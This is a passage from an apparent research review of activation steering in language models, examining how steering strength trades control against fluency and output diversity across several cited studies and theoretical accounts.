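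Steering with SAE features has had similar results. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that amplifying a refusal feature made a model harder to trick into harmful answers but lowered its scores on several general benchmarks, even on harmless questions unrelated to refusal. Raj also cites *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), a study of feature steering, as evidence that it reduces accuracy and output quality. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, steering with SAE features reduced fluency nearly as much as it improved control on the smaller model (0.13 against 0.16), and by more than it improved control on the larger one (0.23 against 0.20). Choosing features by how well they detect the concept did not help here either. Features chosen for their effect on the output, as in the study by Arad and colleagues, might work better.

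### Where the decline begins

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, give the most detailed evidence on where quality starts to fall in longer text. They used difference-of-means vectors to steer summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. They tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, at steering strengths from −5 to 5, usually with 250 documents per setting. Besides perplexity and distinct-2, they measured how closely each summary matched one written by a person, which matters because a fluent summary can be wrong.

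When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was steered for sentiment, the match between its summaries and human ones stayed level at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fell steadily beyond that range. When it was steered for toxicity, the match fell sharply above 1. Strengths beyond 2 in either direction substantially damaged the text in all the models, although larger models remained coherent at strengths that ruined the output of smaller ones.

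A range of strengths where quality stays flat is useful only if steering changes the output within it. Strengths between −1 and 1 had only a small effect on topic, and the clear gains came above 1. Sentiment was more responsive. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's news summaries, average sentiment, scored from −1 to 1, was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.20 at a steering strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. Moderate steering can therefore change the tone noticeably before the text gets visibly worse, but the largest changes come near or beyond the point where quality begins to fall.

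As steering strength increased, the summaries first included made-up facts that fitted the target, such as happy events that were not in the article when the target was positive sentiment. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. Steering for sentiment produced many more made-up facts than steering for readability, presumably because a summary can be simplified without changing the events, while making a summary of bad news upbeat requires adding good news.

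The first stage is easy to miss. A summary with an invented happy ending may get the top score for fluency and have a normal type-token ratio. Measuring its word overlap with a human summary may reveal the problem, but only roughly, because choosing different details also lowers the overlap. A study that measures only fluency will therefore place the start of the damage too late.

A coarse rating scale can make fluency look flat when it is falling slightly, because a judge who chooses between 0, 1 and 2 will give the same rating to a good sentence and a slightly worse one. Raj used a much finer measure, the steered model's average log-probability on about 33,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. It worsened closely in line with the length of the push relative to the length of the activation, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across the 56 cases and between 0.56 and 0.91 within each model. This is compatible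 with a small loss of fluency that begins well before a judge would notice it, but doesn't prove one, because a correlation across cases doesn't show what happens when the push is near zero.

Bas and Novak found that coherence and relevance fell continuously as strength increased. But their lowest strength was 1, so they would have missed any range below that where quality held steady. They also found, for a vegan persona, that vectors made from more examples could be used at higher strengths before quality collapsed. They attribute this to noise averaging out, which is plausible. But they also report that the difference between positive and negative activations shrank as examples were added. A shorter vector steers less at the same α, so some of the apparent benefit may come from weaker steering.

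### Why control can fall as well

Past a certain strength, more steering can produce less of the target. In the 50-behaviour study, trait expression generally rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined. A minority of behaviours, mostly to do with formatting, benefited from stronger steering. Braun and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with topic, which became steadily more prominent up to a strength of 2 but was less prominent at 5.

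A trait can appear only in coherent text, so a model that repeats fragments no longer sounds agreeable or neurotic, even though the target feature's activation does not weaken. Braun and colleagues used three topic measures, one of which was the share of tokens belonging to the topic's most characteristic words. Repeating those words would have raised this share, but it fell along with the other two measures at a steering strength of 5, which suggests that the output had lost even the topic's vocabulary.

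With other targets, the measured effect can keep rising as the text breaks down. Classifiers detected little toxicity until the steering strength reached about 2. By then the summaries often repeated toxic words in a loop, so the classifiers detected more toxicity even though the text was barely coherent. The strength at which control appears to peak therefore depends on how control is measured as well as on the model.

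Past the strength that gives the highest concept rating, reducing the strength improves both control and quality, so the two no longer trade off. Yang and colleagues leave this range out of their main charts by ending each method's curve at its highest concept rating. An average over a wide range of strengths includes these excessive strengths and can make steering look much worse than it is at a well-chosen setting.

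### Exceptions

If a target needs only weak steering, the strength may stay within the range where fluency is flat. Asking for the target in the prompt as well can reduce the strength needed. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, Braun and colleagues moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction with a prompt and a steering strength of 0.5. Steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for a similar shift. Combining the two also made the 3-billion-parameter Llama model write toxic summaries at moderate strengths without a complete breakdown in the text, which steering alone had not done.

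At the same strength, however, prompting and steering together damaged the text more than steering alone did, especially at strengths above 1. The combination can still produce better text at the same level of control, because it reaches that level with much weaker steering. This advantage shrank at high strengths, where the text broke down with or without the prompt.

Weak steering can improve abilities it was not meant to affect. On the smaller Gemma model, Yang and colleagues found that some vectors raised accuracy on MMLU at low strength. Reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain did not come from just disturbing the model slightly. They suspect that the steered concept overlaps with the ability being tested. However, MMLU tests knowledge rather than fluency, and no activation method improved fluency at the strengths chosen for the comparison.

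The better-documented exceptions for fluency are cases where steering does not reduce it. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports personality vectors that left fluency largely intact. The instruction-tuned models in the study by Macocco and colleagues were also fluent, but they are not another exception because steering barely affected them.

Steering did worse than prompting and fine-tuning at adding concepts, but better than both at removing toxicity. For the removal test, Macocco and colleagues built the steering methods from 356 toxic and 379 harmless texts and gave the models prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. The ranking may have reversed partly because a request to write about carrots leaves few acceptable answers, while a reply that only has to avoid insults can be about almost any subject.

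The free-text results in Raj point in the same direction for two of the three behaviours. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering against sycophancy lowered its score from 2.29 to 1.35, while steering towards it raised the score only to 2.77. Steering against refusal lowered that score from 2.62 to 2.25, and steering towards refusal failed to raise it at all. Hallucination was the odd one out, since its score rose by about 0.2 whichever way Raj steered. (A judge model gave these scores, and Raj did not check them against human ratings.)

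Steering a model away from a behavior can still reduce text quality, even when control is better. Of the 12 prompts on which Llama 3.1 failed to finish a response, seven involved steering away from refusal. The summaries do not settle the question, because they contained almost no toxicity even without steering, and steering away from it had no measurable effect.

### A cost beyond a threshold

The evidence does not show that steering reduces fluency at every strength. All 19 activation methods reduced fluency in the largest comparison, but the way Yang and colleagues chose the strengths makes such losses likely. They maximised the harmonic mean of control, relevance and fluency, which keeps rising as long as extra strength improves control without harming the other two. The chosen strength will therefore usually be one at which relevance or fluency has already begun to fall, so losses there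 are weak evidence of losses at lower strengths. The flat range in the summaries is evidence against a loss at every strength, but the measures used there were too coarse to rule out a small one.

There is much better evidence that steering reduces fluency beyond some threshold than that every increase in strength does. This pattern appears with difference-of-means vectors in models from three families, across several kinds of text, and with judges, word counts and human-written references as measures. The threshold varies. In one Llama model it was a strength of about 1.5 for sentiment and 1 for toxicity, and both values would probably be lower if the measure were sensitive to invented facts. A strength that was safe for one target, model or task is therefore a poor guide to what will be safe for another.

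The claim that steering reduces text quality more than prompting does holds over a narrower range. It is well supported in the situation SteerScope tests, which is adding a concept that can be described in words to an instruction-tuned model that follows such descriptions. It is weaker where prompting can't achieve the desired effect. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a prompt for positive sentiment had almost no effect on quality but reached only 0.27, while steering at a strength of 2 reached 0.79. Prompting also controlled the output less well than steering when the goal was to remove toxicity, so the two methods would have to be compared at equal control to tell which one reduces quality less.

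## Does stronger steering reduce diversity?

Steering can reduce diversity within one output, when the model repeats words and phrases, or between outputs, when it gives nearly the same answer to different prompts or to repeated runs of one prompt. Neither loss has to make the text less fluent, so fluency ratings are a poor measure of diversity. For example, if a model answers a hundred requests for a story with well-written stories about a lighthouse keeper, a judge that reads them one at a time will rate them all as fluent. A single answer can also make the same point in ten different sentences, all of them grammatical.

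### Diversity as strength increases

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, measured both kinds of diversity at increasing steering strengths. Classifiers that detect bad behaviour in language models need training examples of it, but well-trained models rarely produce any, so the team tested whether steering could generate them. They steered for four concepts: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness (contradicting a supplied document or adding claims it doesn't support).

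For each concept, they built vectors from 128 pairs of examples in four ways: difference of means, the same vector rescaled to length 1, the weights of a logistic-regression classifier, and recursive feature machines, which find the direction that a trained predictor is most sensitive to. They added the vectors at every layer of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1. For each setting, they generated one answer of up to 256 tokens to each of 100 prompts.

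Diversity within an answer was measured with MTLD, which is roughly the number of words before the type-token ratio drops to a fixed level. MTLD depends less on text length than the plain ratio does. Diversity between answers was measured by how well the whole set compresses. A compression program stores a repeated passage once and refers back to it, so similar answers take up less space than varied ones. If one set shrinks from 100 kilobytes to 25 and another from 100 to 50, their compression ratios are 4 and 2, and the second set is more diverse.

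Diversity between answers fell as steering strength increased in seven of the eight combinations of concept and model, with correlations as low as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model, where the correlation was +0.73. Diversity within answers also fell in all combinations except toxicity in the larger model, but the correlations for toxicity and unfaithfulness were close to zero.

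Deshpande and colleagues conclude that steering damages diversity between answers more severely. The correlations don't establish this, because they measure how regular a decline is, not how large. They are also calculated from different data, with 1,000 separate answers for MTLD but only ten values, one per strength, for compression. If a measure falls by a tenth of its standard deviation at each of ten strengths, its correlation with strength is about −0.28 across 1,000 separate answers, but about −0.94 across the ten averages, where most of the noise has cancelled out. Diversity between answers may well have fallen further, but showing that would require comparing the sizes of the two declines.

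### Classifiers trained on steered text

The team then replaced the bad examples in existing training data with steered answers from the smaller OLMo model and kept the harmless examples. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each mixture and tested it on real examples. This produced 112 classifiers, one for each combination of four concepts, four methods and seven strengths (0.4 to 1). For comparison, they also trained classifiers on the original examples and on answers from a model prompted to misbehave. The scores below are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

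| Concept | Original examples | Prompted answers | Best steered answers | Steered runs that beat prompting (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 |

Steered answers beat prompted ones in 29 of the 112 runs, or 41 of 136 when an extra set of runs that steered at only one layer is included. The paper's main claim, that steering beat prompting on three of the four concepts, rests on comparing the best of 28 steered runs with a single prompted one. Two of four is a fairer count, because the margin for hallucination is only 0.002, and the steered run with the best validation score reached 0.988 on the test, just below prompting.

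The effect of stronger steering on the quality of the training data depended on the method. With plain difference of means, the hallucination classifier's score fell from 0.988 at a strength of 0.4 to 0.645 at 1. With the other three methods, it rose from roughly 0.94 to 0.99 over the same range of strengths. Their vectors are probably shorter, so the same strength changes the model's activations less.

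It is also hard to tell how much the loss of diversity contributed to the bad results. Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing the strength by the harmonic mean of concept expression, coherence and diversity. For sycophancy, adding the most helpful diversity measure to the harmonic mean raised its correlation with the classifier's score from 0.38 to 0.43. For unfaithfulness, the correlation rose from −0.05 to 0.27, which could easily be chance with 28 runs. In the single-layer runs, the three-part score correlated much more strongly, at 0.62 to 0.65. But changing the strength alters expression, coherence, diversity and length together, and no experiment in the study varied diversity alone. Length could matter a good deal, since answers generally got shorter as strength increased in the smaller model and longer in the larger one, and a classifier can learn to detect unusual lengths instead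 of bad behaviour.

### What loop detectors and word counts miss

Many steering studies check for degeneration with simple rules that detect loops. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* compared such rules with a measure of vocabulary in instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Its grid of experiments combined different pushes (one SAE feature, several features together, or a random direction) with different strengths. The loop detector flags answers with fewer than 20 characters, the same word at least six times in a row, or at least 21 identical characters in a row. The vocabulary measure, called the diversity ratio, is the average type-token ratio of the steered answers divided by that of unsteered answers to the same prompts, so 1 means no change.

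The two checks gave opposite results when the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was steered with a combination of three features, associated with philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. At a strength of −1,000, the answers kept 95% of baseline diversity, but the detector flagged 30.6% of them. At +500, the answers kept only 35% of it, and the detector flagged none.

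A loop of one word can be too short to affect the vocabulary count much. Suppose a 100-word answer has 65 different words, and a loop replaces five consecutive words that each occur only once with copies of the word just before them. The detector flags the answer because that word now appears six times in a row, but 60 different words remain and the diversity ratio is still 0.92. The detector can also miss repetition that lowers the vocabulary count. A sentence of ten different words repeated ten times has a type-token ratio of 0.1, but the detector doesn't flag it because no word ever follows itself.

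A high diversity ratio can result from breakdown, because invented words and strings of unrelated words count as variety. When the study suppressed other sets of three features as a control, one set had a diversity ratio of 1.17, but the detector flagged 54.2% of its answers. In another experiment, Qwen produced fragments separated by commas, which passed all three loop rules. This text was also nearly as predictable to the unsteered model as normal answers. The breakdown was visible only in the type-token ratio, which fell from 0.62 without steering to 0.09.

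The +500 setting also made answers to different prompts more alike, which the diversity ratio doesn't capture because it measures variety only within answers. When asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine or the steps for changing a tyre, the model used words such as "consciousness" and "existence" in 89% of its answers, compared with 3% without steering.

### Where diversity held or rose

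Some pushes changed the model's style without reducing its vocabulary. Steering one feature at −200 cut Gemma's disclaimers about being a language model from 97% to 61% of answers to prompts about itself, and made it refer to itself as "we" in all of them. Diversity stayed at 0.98. In Llama, steering a feature at +10 introduced science and AI capabilities into 50 to 80% of answers to the practical prompts, and diversity rose slightly, to 1.09. Pushing the same features harder removed these good results, as the table shows.

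| Model and prompts | Moderate strength | Diversity ratio | Higher strength | Diversity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, questions about itself | −200 | 0.98 | −400 | 0.36 |
| Llama, practical tasks | +10 | 1.09 | +17.9 | 0.79 |
| Qwen, questions about its identity | −500 | 0.94 | −1,000 | 0.58 |
| Qwen, questions about its identity | +500 | 0.46 | +1,000 | 0.16 |

The loop detector flagged no answers in the moderate settings, including the one where Qwen's diversity had already fallen by more than half. The direction of the push also mattered for Qwen, which kept nearly all its diversity at −500 but less than half at +500 with the same feature. The three-feature push is an exception to the pattern in the table, because its ratio rose from 0.56 at −500 to 0.95 at −1,000. But the detector flagged nearly a third of the answers at −1,000, so the higher ratio does not mean that the text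 recovered.

The rise in diversity between answers for sycophancy in the smaller OLMo model is harder to interpret. Assistants often give stock replies, and steering away from them could produce real variety. But coherence generally fell as steering strength increased in that study, and incoherent text compresses poorly, as varied text does, so some of the apparent diversity may be incoherence.

### Intended narrowing and collapse

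Steering pushes texts toward the same concept, so some loss of diversity between outputs is intended. Unsteered text is therefore a poor baseline for measuring unwanted loss. Text prompted to express the same concept is a better baseline, but only if it expresses the concept as clearly as the steered text does.

Suppose a model writes four descriptions of a place, and each pair of descriptions scores 0.5 for sharing a subject and 0.5 for sharing a setting. Without steering, the model describes a beach, an office, a forest and a station, so the average similarity is 0. When prompted to write about carrots, it places them in a garden, a kitchen, a market and a stable. All six pairs share a subject, so the average is 0.5. When steered toward carrots, it places them in a kitchen three times and in a garden once. All six pairs still share a subject and three also share a setting, so the average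 rises to 0.75.

Compared with the unsteered text, steering has raised similarity by 0.75. Compared with the prompted text, it has raised it by 0.25, and only this part is a candidate for collapse. The comparison works because all the prompted texts are about carrots too. If the prompt had produced carrots in only two of four descriptions, one pair would share a subject and the average would be 0.08. Steering would then look worse by 0.67, mostly because it had done its job better. (Prompted text can itself be monotonous, so matching it would not prove that steering is harmless.)

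Three studies include both prompting and steering, but none compares the diversity of their outputs when both express the target equally clearly. Macocco and colleagues measured similarity between outputs for both methods, but the methods differed in how clearly they expressed the concepts. Deshpande and colleagues had prompted and steered answers for the same behaviours, but compared them using classifiers trained on those answers rather than comparing their diversity. Yang and colleagues included prompts in their comparison of 23 methods but did not measure diversity. These studies therefore do not show how much of the loss of diversity goes beyond what the target requires.

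The objection is weaker for variety within one output. A text about carrots can use as many different words as a text about anything else, although a target such as simple language calls for a smaller vocabulary. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, 50 random directions on Qwen at a strength of −1,000 reduced diversity to 0.65, the same as a single feature did. Random directions have no target, so none of the loss they caused was intended.

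On Llama, random pushes reduced diversity much less, with ratios of 0.90 and 0.94. Suppressing the feature for science and AI capabilities with a push of the same length reduced the ratio to 0.27 on practical tasks, such as writing a soup recipe. Before steering, those answers contained none of the feature's typical vocabulary, so the removal of talk about AI does not explain why they became repetitive. In both models, therefore, at least some of the loss of diversity within outputs was collapse.

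### Steering designed for variety

Concept steering pushes every output in the same direction. One can instead push outputs apart, as Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, do with a method called STARS. The model writes several answers to one prompt in parallel. At each token, STARS takes the activations of all the answers at one layer and gives each answer its own steering vector. The vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, and the method chooses them to make the volume spanned by the steered activations as large as possible:

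maximise det[(H + V)ᵀ(H + V)],

where the columns of H are the activations and those of V are the steering vectors. The determinant is the square of the volume. With two answers, the volume is the area of a parallelogram. If both activations are (3, 0), the parallelogram is flat and its area is 0. Adding (0.7, 0.7) to one and (0.7, −0.7) to the other gives (3.7, 0.7) and (3.7, −0.7), with an area of about 5.2. Solving the problem fully at every token would be too slow, so STARS takes a single approximate step.

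Zhu and colleagues first had models write 20 software tests per program and measured what share of the program's lines the tests ran. STARS raised coverage from 60.0% to 91.1% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model at the highest sampling temperature they tried. (A higher temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often.) Part of this gain came from better individual tests, since a single test covered 82.2% of lines with STARS and 57.2% without it. Using all 20 tests added 8.9 percentage points with STARS and 2.8 without it, so the tests also complemented one another better.

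Validity, the share of tests with correct syntax, rose from 18.1% to 72.2% on Qwen but fell from 89.9% to 79.8% on a small Gemma model, although the paper claims improvements on every metric.

On a second task, producing scientific ideas from keywords, a judge model scored the number and variety of ideas from 0 to 10. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model at a temperature of 0.2, STARS raised this score from 2.68 to 5.09, with hardly any change in originality, feasibility or clarity. Without steering, raising the temperature to 1 was enough to reach 5.42, and adding STARS at that temperature brought the score to 5.81. Most of the gain from STARS at low temperature could therefore be achieved without steering.

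## Why does strong steering damage text?

Strong steering may damage text by changing the probabilities of single tokens, by adding noise to abilities unrelated to the target, or by producing activations that the later layers can't use properly. Most of these explanations are compatible. They differ mainly in how much of the damage a better intervention could avoid.

### Effects on next-token probabilities

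*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of α in a heavily simplified language model. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, each prompt contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after prompts about its own concept. The model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. It has no layers, so a prompt's vector goes straight to the prediction step. The steering vector is a difference of means.

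Under these assumptions, a token z responds to steering according to a single number:

M(z) = average log-probability of z after prompts with the target − average log-probability of z after prompts without it.

Adding αv raises the token's logit (its score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities) by αM(z), plus a constant that is the same for all tokens and cancels out. If p₀ is the unsteered probability, the steered one is therefore

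p_α(z) = p₀(z) e^{αM(z)} / Σ p₀(y) e^{αM(y)},

with the sum running over every token y. Suppose the text so far is "She likes" and the target is vegetables. Only three tokens are possible: "carrots" (M = 2), "vegetables" (M = 1) and "music" (M = 0).

| α | "carrots" | "vegetables" | "music" | Both target words | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% | 26% | 0.09 |
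| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% | 57% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 87% | 1.58 |
| 4 | 84% | 14% | 3% | 97% | 3.13 |
| 6 | 98% | 2% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 6.76 |

A token gains probability while its M is above the current probability-weighted average of M. Steering keeps raising that average, so "vegetables" peaks at about 32% near α = 2.25 and then falls as "carrots" gains probability, even though both words are on target. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except that tokens with the highest M rise throughout and those with the lowest fall throughout. Target tokens peak at higher strengths than other tokens. The total probability of the target follows an S-shaped curve, as in the fifth column.

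At α = 2, the three words are closer in probability than without steering. As steering gets stronger, the next word can therefore become less predictable before it becomes almost certain.

The last column is the rise in cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, when those tokens follow the unsteered probabilities. For small α, the theorem gives

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ α² × (variance of M),

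with the variance averaged over prompts. There is no term in α alone because the model is assumed to predict its training data perfectly. It starts at the lowest possible cross-entropy, so a small step in either direction makes things worse. The approximation is only local. In the example the variance is 0.118, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.24 at α = 2, less than half of the true 0.53.

A separate result covers real transformers at very large α. Each layer normalises its input (rescales it to a standard size) before the attention and feedforward steps, so what the layer adds stays bounded, while αv grows without limit. As α → ±∞, the logits y approach

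y → Norm(±v)Wᵀ,

where Norm is the final normalisation and W is the matrix of the prediction head. The prompt has dropped out. A model that always picks the likeliest token would then repeat one token for ever, as in the "hair hair hair" output described earlier, while a model that samples would draw unrelated words from a fixed list.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 models and 12 concepts. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 in every model. It levelled off at large strengths because of normalisation, which the simplified model lacks. They also used a judge model to measure the share of outputs showing the concept, which mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

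At α = 200, the dominant tokens fit the concept ("happiness" and "laughter" for joy), but they were generally not the tokens with the most extreme M when steering was applied at an intermediate layer. The simplified model therefore predicts the shapes of the curves better than it predicts which words dominate. The model also implies that the target's probability never falls. This is compatible with the decline in trait ratings at excessive strengths, because target words repeated in a loop still count towards that probability.

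### Linear gains and quadratic losses

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, reach a similar curve from different assumptions. Their measure of control, B, is the probability of answers that show the desired behaviour minus the probability of answers that show the opposite. They assume that steering changes the final activation in a direction that separates the two kinds of answer. Then

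B(α) ≥ tanh(kα + arctanh B₀),

where B₀ is the value without steering and k depends on the model and on how well the direction separates the answers. The right-hand side is roughly a straight line in the middle and flattens as it approaches 1.

Their measure of quality is the probability P of the correct answer to a question unrelated to the target. Here they assume that steering adds random noise to the logits of the likeliest answers. If it raises one wrong answer's logit by x and lowers another's by x, their combined weight goes from 2 to e^x + e^−x, or about 2 + x². The linear parts cancel and the quadratic part remains. The resulting bound is

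P(α) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) c (1 + sα²)],

where P₀ is the value without steering, c is between 0 and 1, and s grows with the variance of the noise. The bound holds with a probability of 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely answers, so about 0.8 for ten of them.

If the gain is aα and the loss is bα², in units that make them comparable, the net benefit is

N(α) = aα − bα².

Its slope is a − 2bα, which is zero at

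α* = a/(2b).

At the best strength, the net benefit is a²/(4b), and it returns to zero at α = a/b. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the best strength is 2, where the gain is 0.8 and the loss is 0.4. Above 4, steering does more harm than good. Halving b doubles both the best strength and the net benefit at that strength. The values of a and b depend on how many points of quality one chooses to count as equal to one point of control.

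The approximation fails in several situations:

- At high strength the gain flattens, because B can't exceed 1. The loss flattens too. The bound on P falls in proportion to 1/α² instead of following the parabola below zero.
- If the model almost never shows the behaviour, the gain starts very slowly. The slope of the tanh curve at α = 0 is k(1 − B₀²), which is 0.75k for B₀ = −0.5 but only about 0.02k for B₀ = −0.99.
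- If the target overlaps with the ability being tested, the loss has a linear part as well. With a loss of gα + bα², the best strength is (a − g)/(2b), and if g is larger than a, any steering in that direction does net harm. A negative g would explain why some vectors raised MMLU accuracy at low strength and lowered it when reversed, as Yang and colleagues found.

The theorem about quality is also weaker than the term "quadratic loss" suggests. It gives only an upper limit on P, and that limit starts above the unsteered value. Wolf and colleagues obtain c of at most 0.5, so for a question with P₀ = 0.6 the limit at α = 0 is at least 0.75. The theorem is therefore consistent with weak steering improving the answer. The evidence that the loss is quadratic near zero comes from the measurements.

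Wolf and colleagues made those measurements on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, steering the base model away from harmful and racist answers and the chat model towards them. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn B from negative to positive, and it moderately reduced MMLU accuracy. Performance on programming problems also peaked near zero strength and fell on both sides. The constants agree less well than the shapes. Fitting the tanh curve gave k between 0.5 and 3, while estimating it from the model's final activations gave 0.1 to 0.4. Almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its peak, so a good quadratic fit can't show whether the loss comes from random noise or from disturbing a well-trained predictor.

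### Activations the model does not normally produce

A model's activations fill only a small part of activation space. Researchers often describe this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The later layers learned to process activations on or near this surface, so steering that pushes an activation far from it may give them input they can't process reliably.

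Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, build a quantitative account on this idea. For each prompt, they take two answers of matching form, one showing the target (A₊) and one showing its opposite (A₋), and calculate how likely the model is to write each. They define

preference = log [P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility = log [(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))].

Preference is the log-odds of the target answer, A₊, against the other answer, A₋. Utility is the log-odds of writing one of these two answers rather than something else. Suppose the unsteered model gives A₊ a probability of 0.02 and A₋ 0.06. Preference is then −1.10 and utility is −2.44. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.01, preference rises to 1.10 and utility falls to −3.18. The model now favours A₊, but the combined probability of the two answers has fallen from 0.08 to 0.04.

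This separation assumes that the probability of a valid answer is independent of its attitude to the target. The utility formula also counts every text other than the two reference answers as a failure, even an equally good answer in different words. Utility can therefore fall because the text broke down or only because the style changed.

In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, preference rose roughly linearly at low steering strength, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength, fell as strength increased in either direction, and eventually stabilised. Xu, Wu and colleagues found similar curves when they scaled up low-rank fine-tuning and direct changes to a few weights in the same way, so the loss of utility is not specific to adding a vector.

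To explain the curves, they introduce a validity factor D, which is near 1 when the activation is close to the manifold and shrinks as steering moves it away:

D(α) = [1 + (α − α₀)²/L]^(−p),

where α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is closest to the manifold, L sets how far it can move before validity drops, and p sets how fast it drops after that. Positive and negative strengths get separate constants. Utility is then a constant times D, plus an offset. Preference is (aα + b)D plus an offset, where a measures how well the steering vector aligns with the target. The push along the target direction keeps growing, but the later layers make less and less use of it, which would account for control that peaks and then declines.

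The curves explain nearly all the variation in the measurements, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the utility curve has eight adjustable constants and takes only α as its input. The fit doesn't involve any measurement of how far an activation is from the manifold, so it would be just as good if some other process produced curves of the same shape. (Xu, Wu and colleagues also used the analysis to design a training method, SPLIT, which rewards preference and utility together.)

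Moving steered activations back toward typical ones is a better test of whether unusual activations damage the text. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind of system often used to generate images, on a language model's activations. Passing steered activations through the diffusion model improved the tradeoff between concept strength and fluency in an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model steered with SAE features. Weakening the steering would only have moved the results along the original tradeoff, so the improvement suggests that part of the fluency loss came from how unusual the activations were and not from the concept itself.

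*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise compares straight and curved paths through activation space, where the target is a probability distribution with a given mean. Moving in a straight line produced next-token predictions far from the target distribution, while following the curve of the model's own activations kept them much closer. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes an architecture whose later layers keep only the strongest features and can discard the rest of a steering push. Its fluency fell more slowly under steering than that of an ordinary model. This evidence is weaker because the two models were trained separately and even their best concept scores were low (about 0.23 and 0.18).

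### Angle and length

A single number α can't control an activation's direction and its length separately. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate them by writing the steered activation as

h' = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) w),

where r is the original length, s is the target direction, and w is the direction of everything else in the activation, at right angles to s. The number γ is the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and the target, and β changes the length.

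In the two-dimensional example from the start, h = (3, 4) has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with the target direction (1, 0). Suppose steering should raise the cosine to 0.9. Keeping the length at 5 gives (4.5, 2.2), so the second coordinate, which represents everything unrelated to the target, falls by almost half. Keeping that coordinate at 4 requires (8.3, 4), which is 1.84 times as long as the original. Setting β = 1.2 gives (5.4, 2.6), which has length 6.

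Aparin and Gaintseva compared six operations of this kind in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets. They first found that classifiers could detect these concepts almost as well from an activation's direction alone as from the whole activation, but were close to chance when given only its length. This supports methods that rotate activations without lengthening them, such as *Spherical Steering*, whose abstract presents rotation as resolving the trade-off.

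Length still affected stability, and strong steering was safer with modest lengthening than with the original length. At γ = 0.7, the highest setting tested, β = 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text in every test split. Modest lengthening reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and hardly changed the effect on the target.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information unrelated to the target. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation. The points (4.5, 2.2) and (5.4, 2.6) have the same direction, so they become the same input once the next layer rescales them. The extra length does reduce the relative weight of what later layers add, because their additions stay the same size but join a longer vector. If those layers respond badly to an unusual direction, lengthening the activation would dampen the effect of that response. At extreme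 lengths it would also suppress their useful contributions, and the output would approach the limit in which the prompt no longer matters.

### Concepts that share directions

A space with d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model has more independent concepts than dimensions, some of them must overlap, however carefully anyone builds the steering vector. In two dimensions, for example, three concepts can be at most 120 degrees apart. At that spacing, moving the activation by 1 along one concept also moves it by −0.5 along each of the others.

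Real overlaps can be far smaller. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so a push of length 10 shifts an unrelated concept by around 0.16. But a model may have millions of concepts, and these small shifts could add up to the random noise that Wolf and colleagues assume. Concepts related to the target probably overlap with it much more.

Gao and colleagues compare a model's activation for a prompt with its activation for the same prompt plus an instruction to include the target concept. They treat the direction from the first activation to the second as the ideal steering direction for that prompt. A steering vector averaged over many examples also has a component perpendicular to this direction, and the concepts mixed into that component may help or hinder the target concept.

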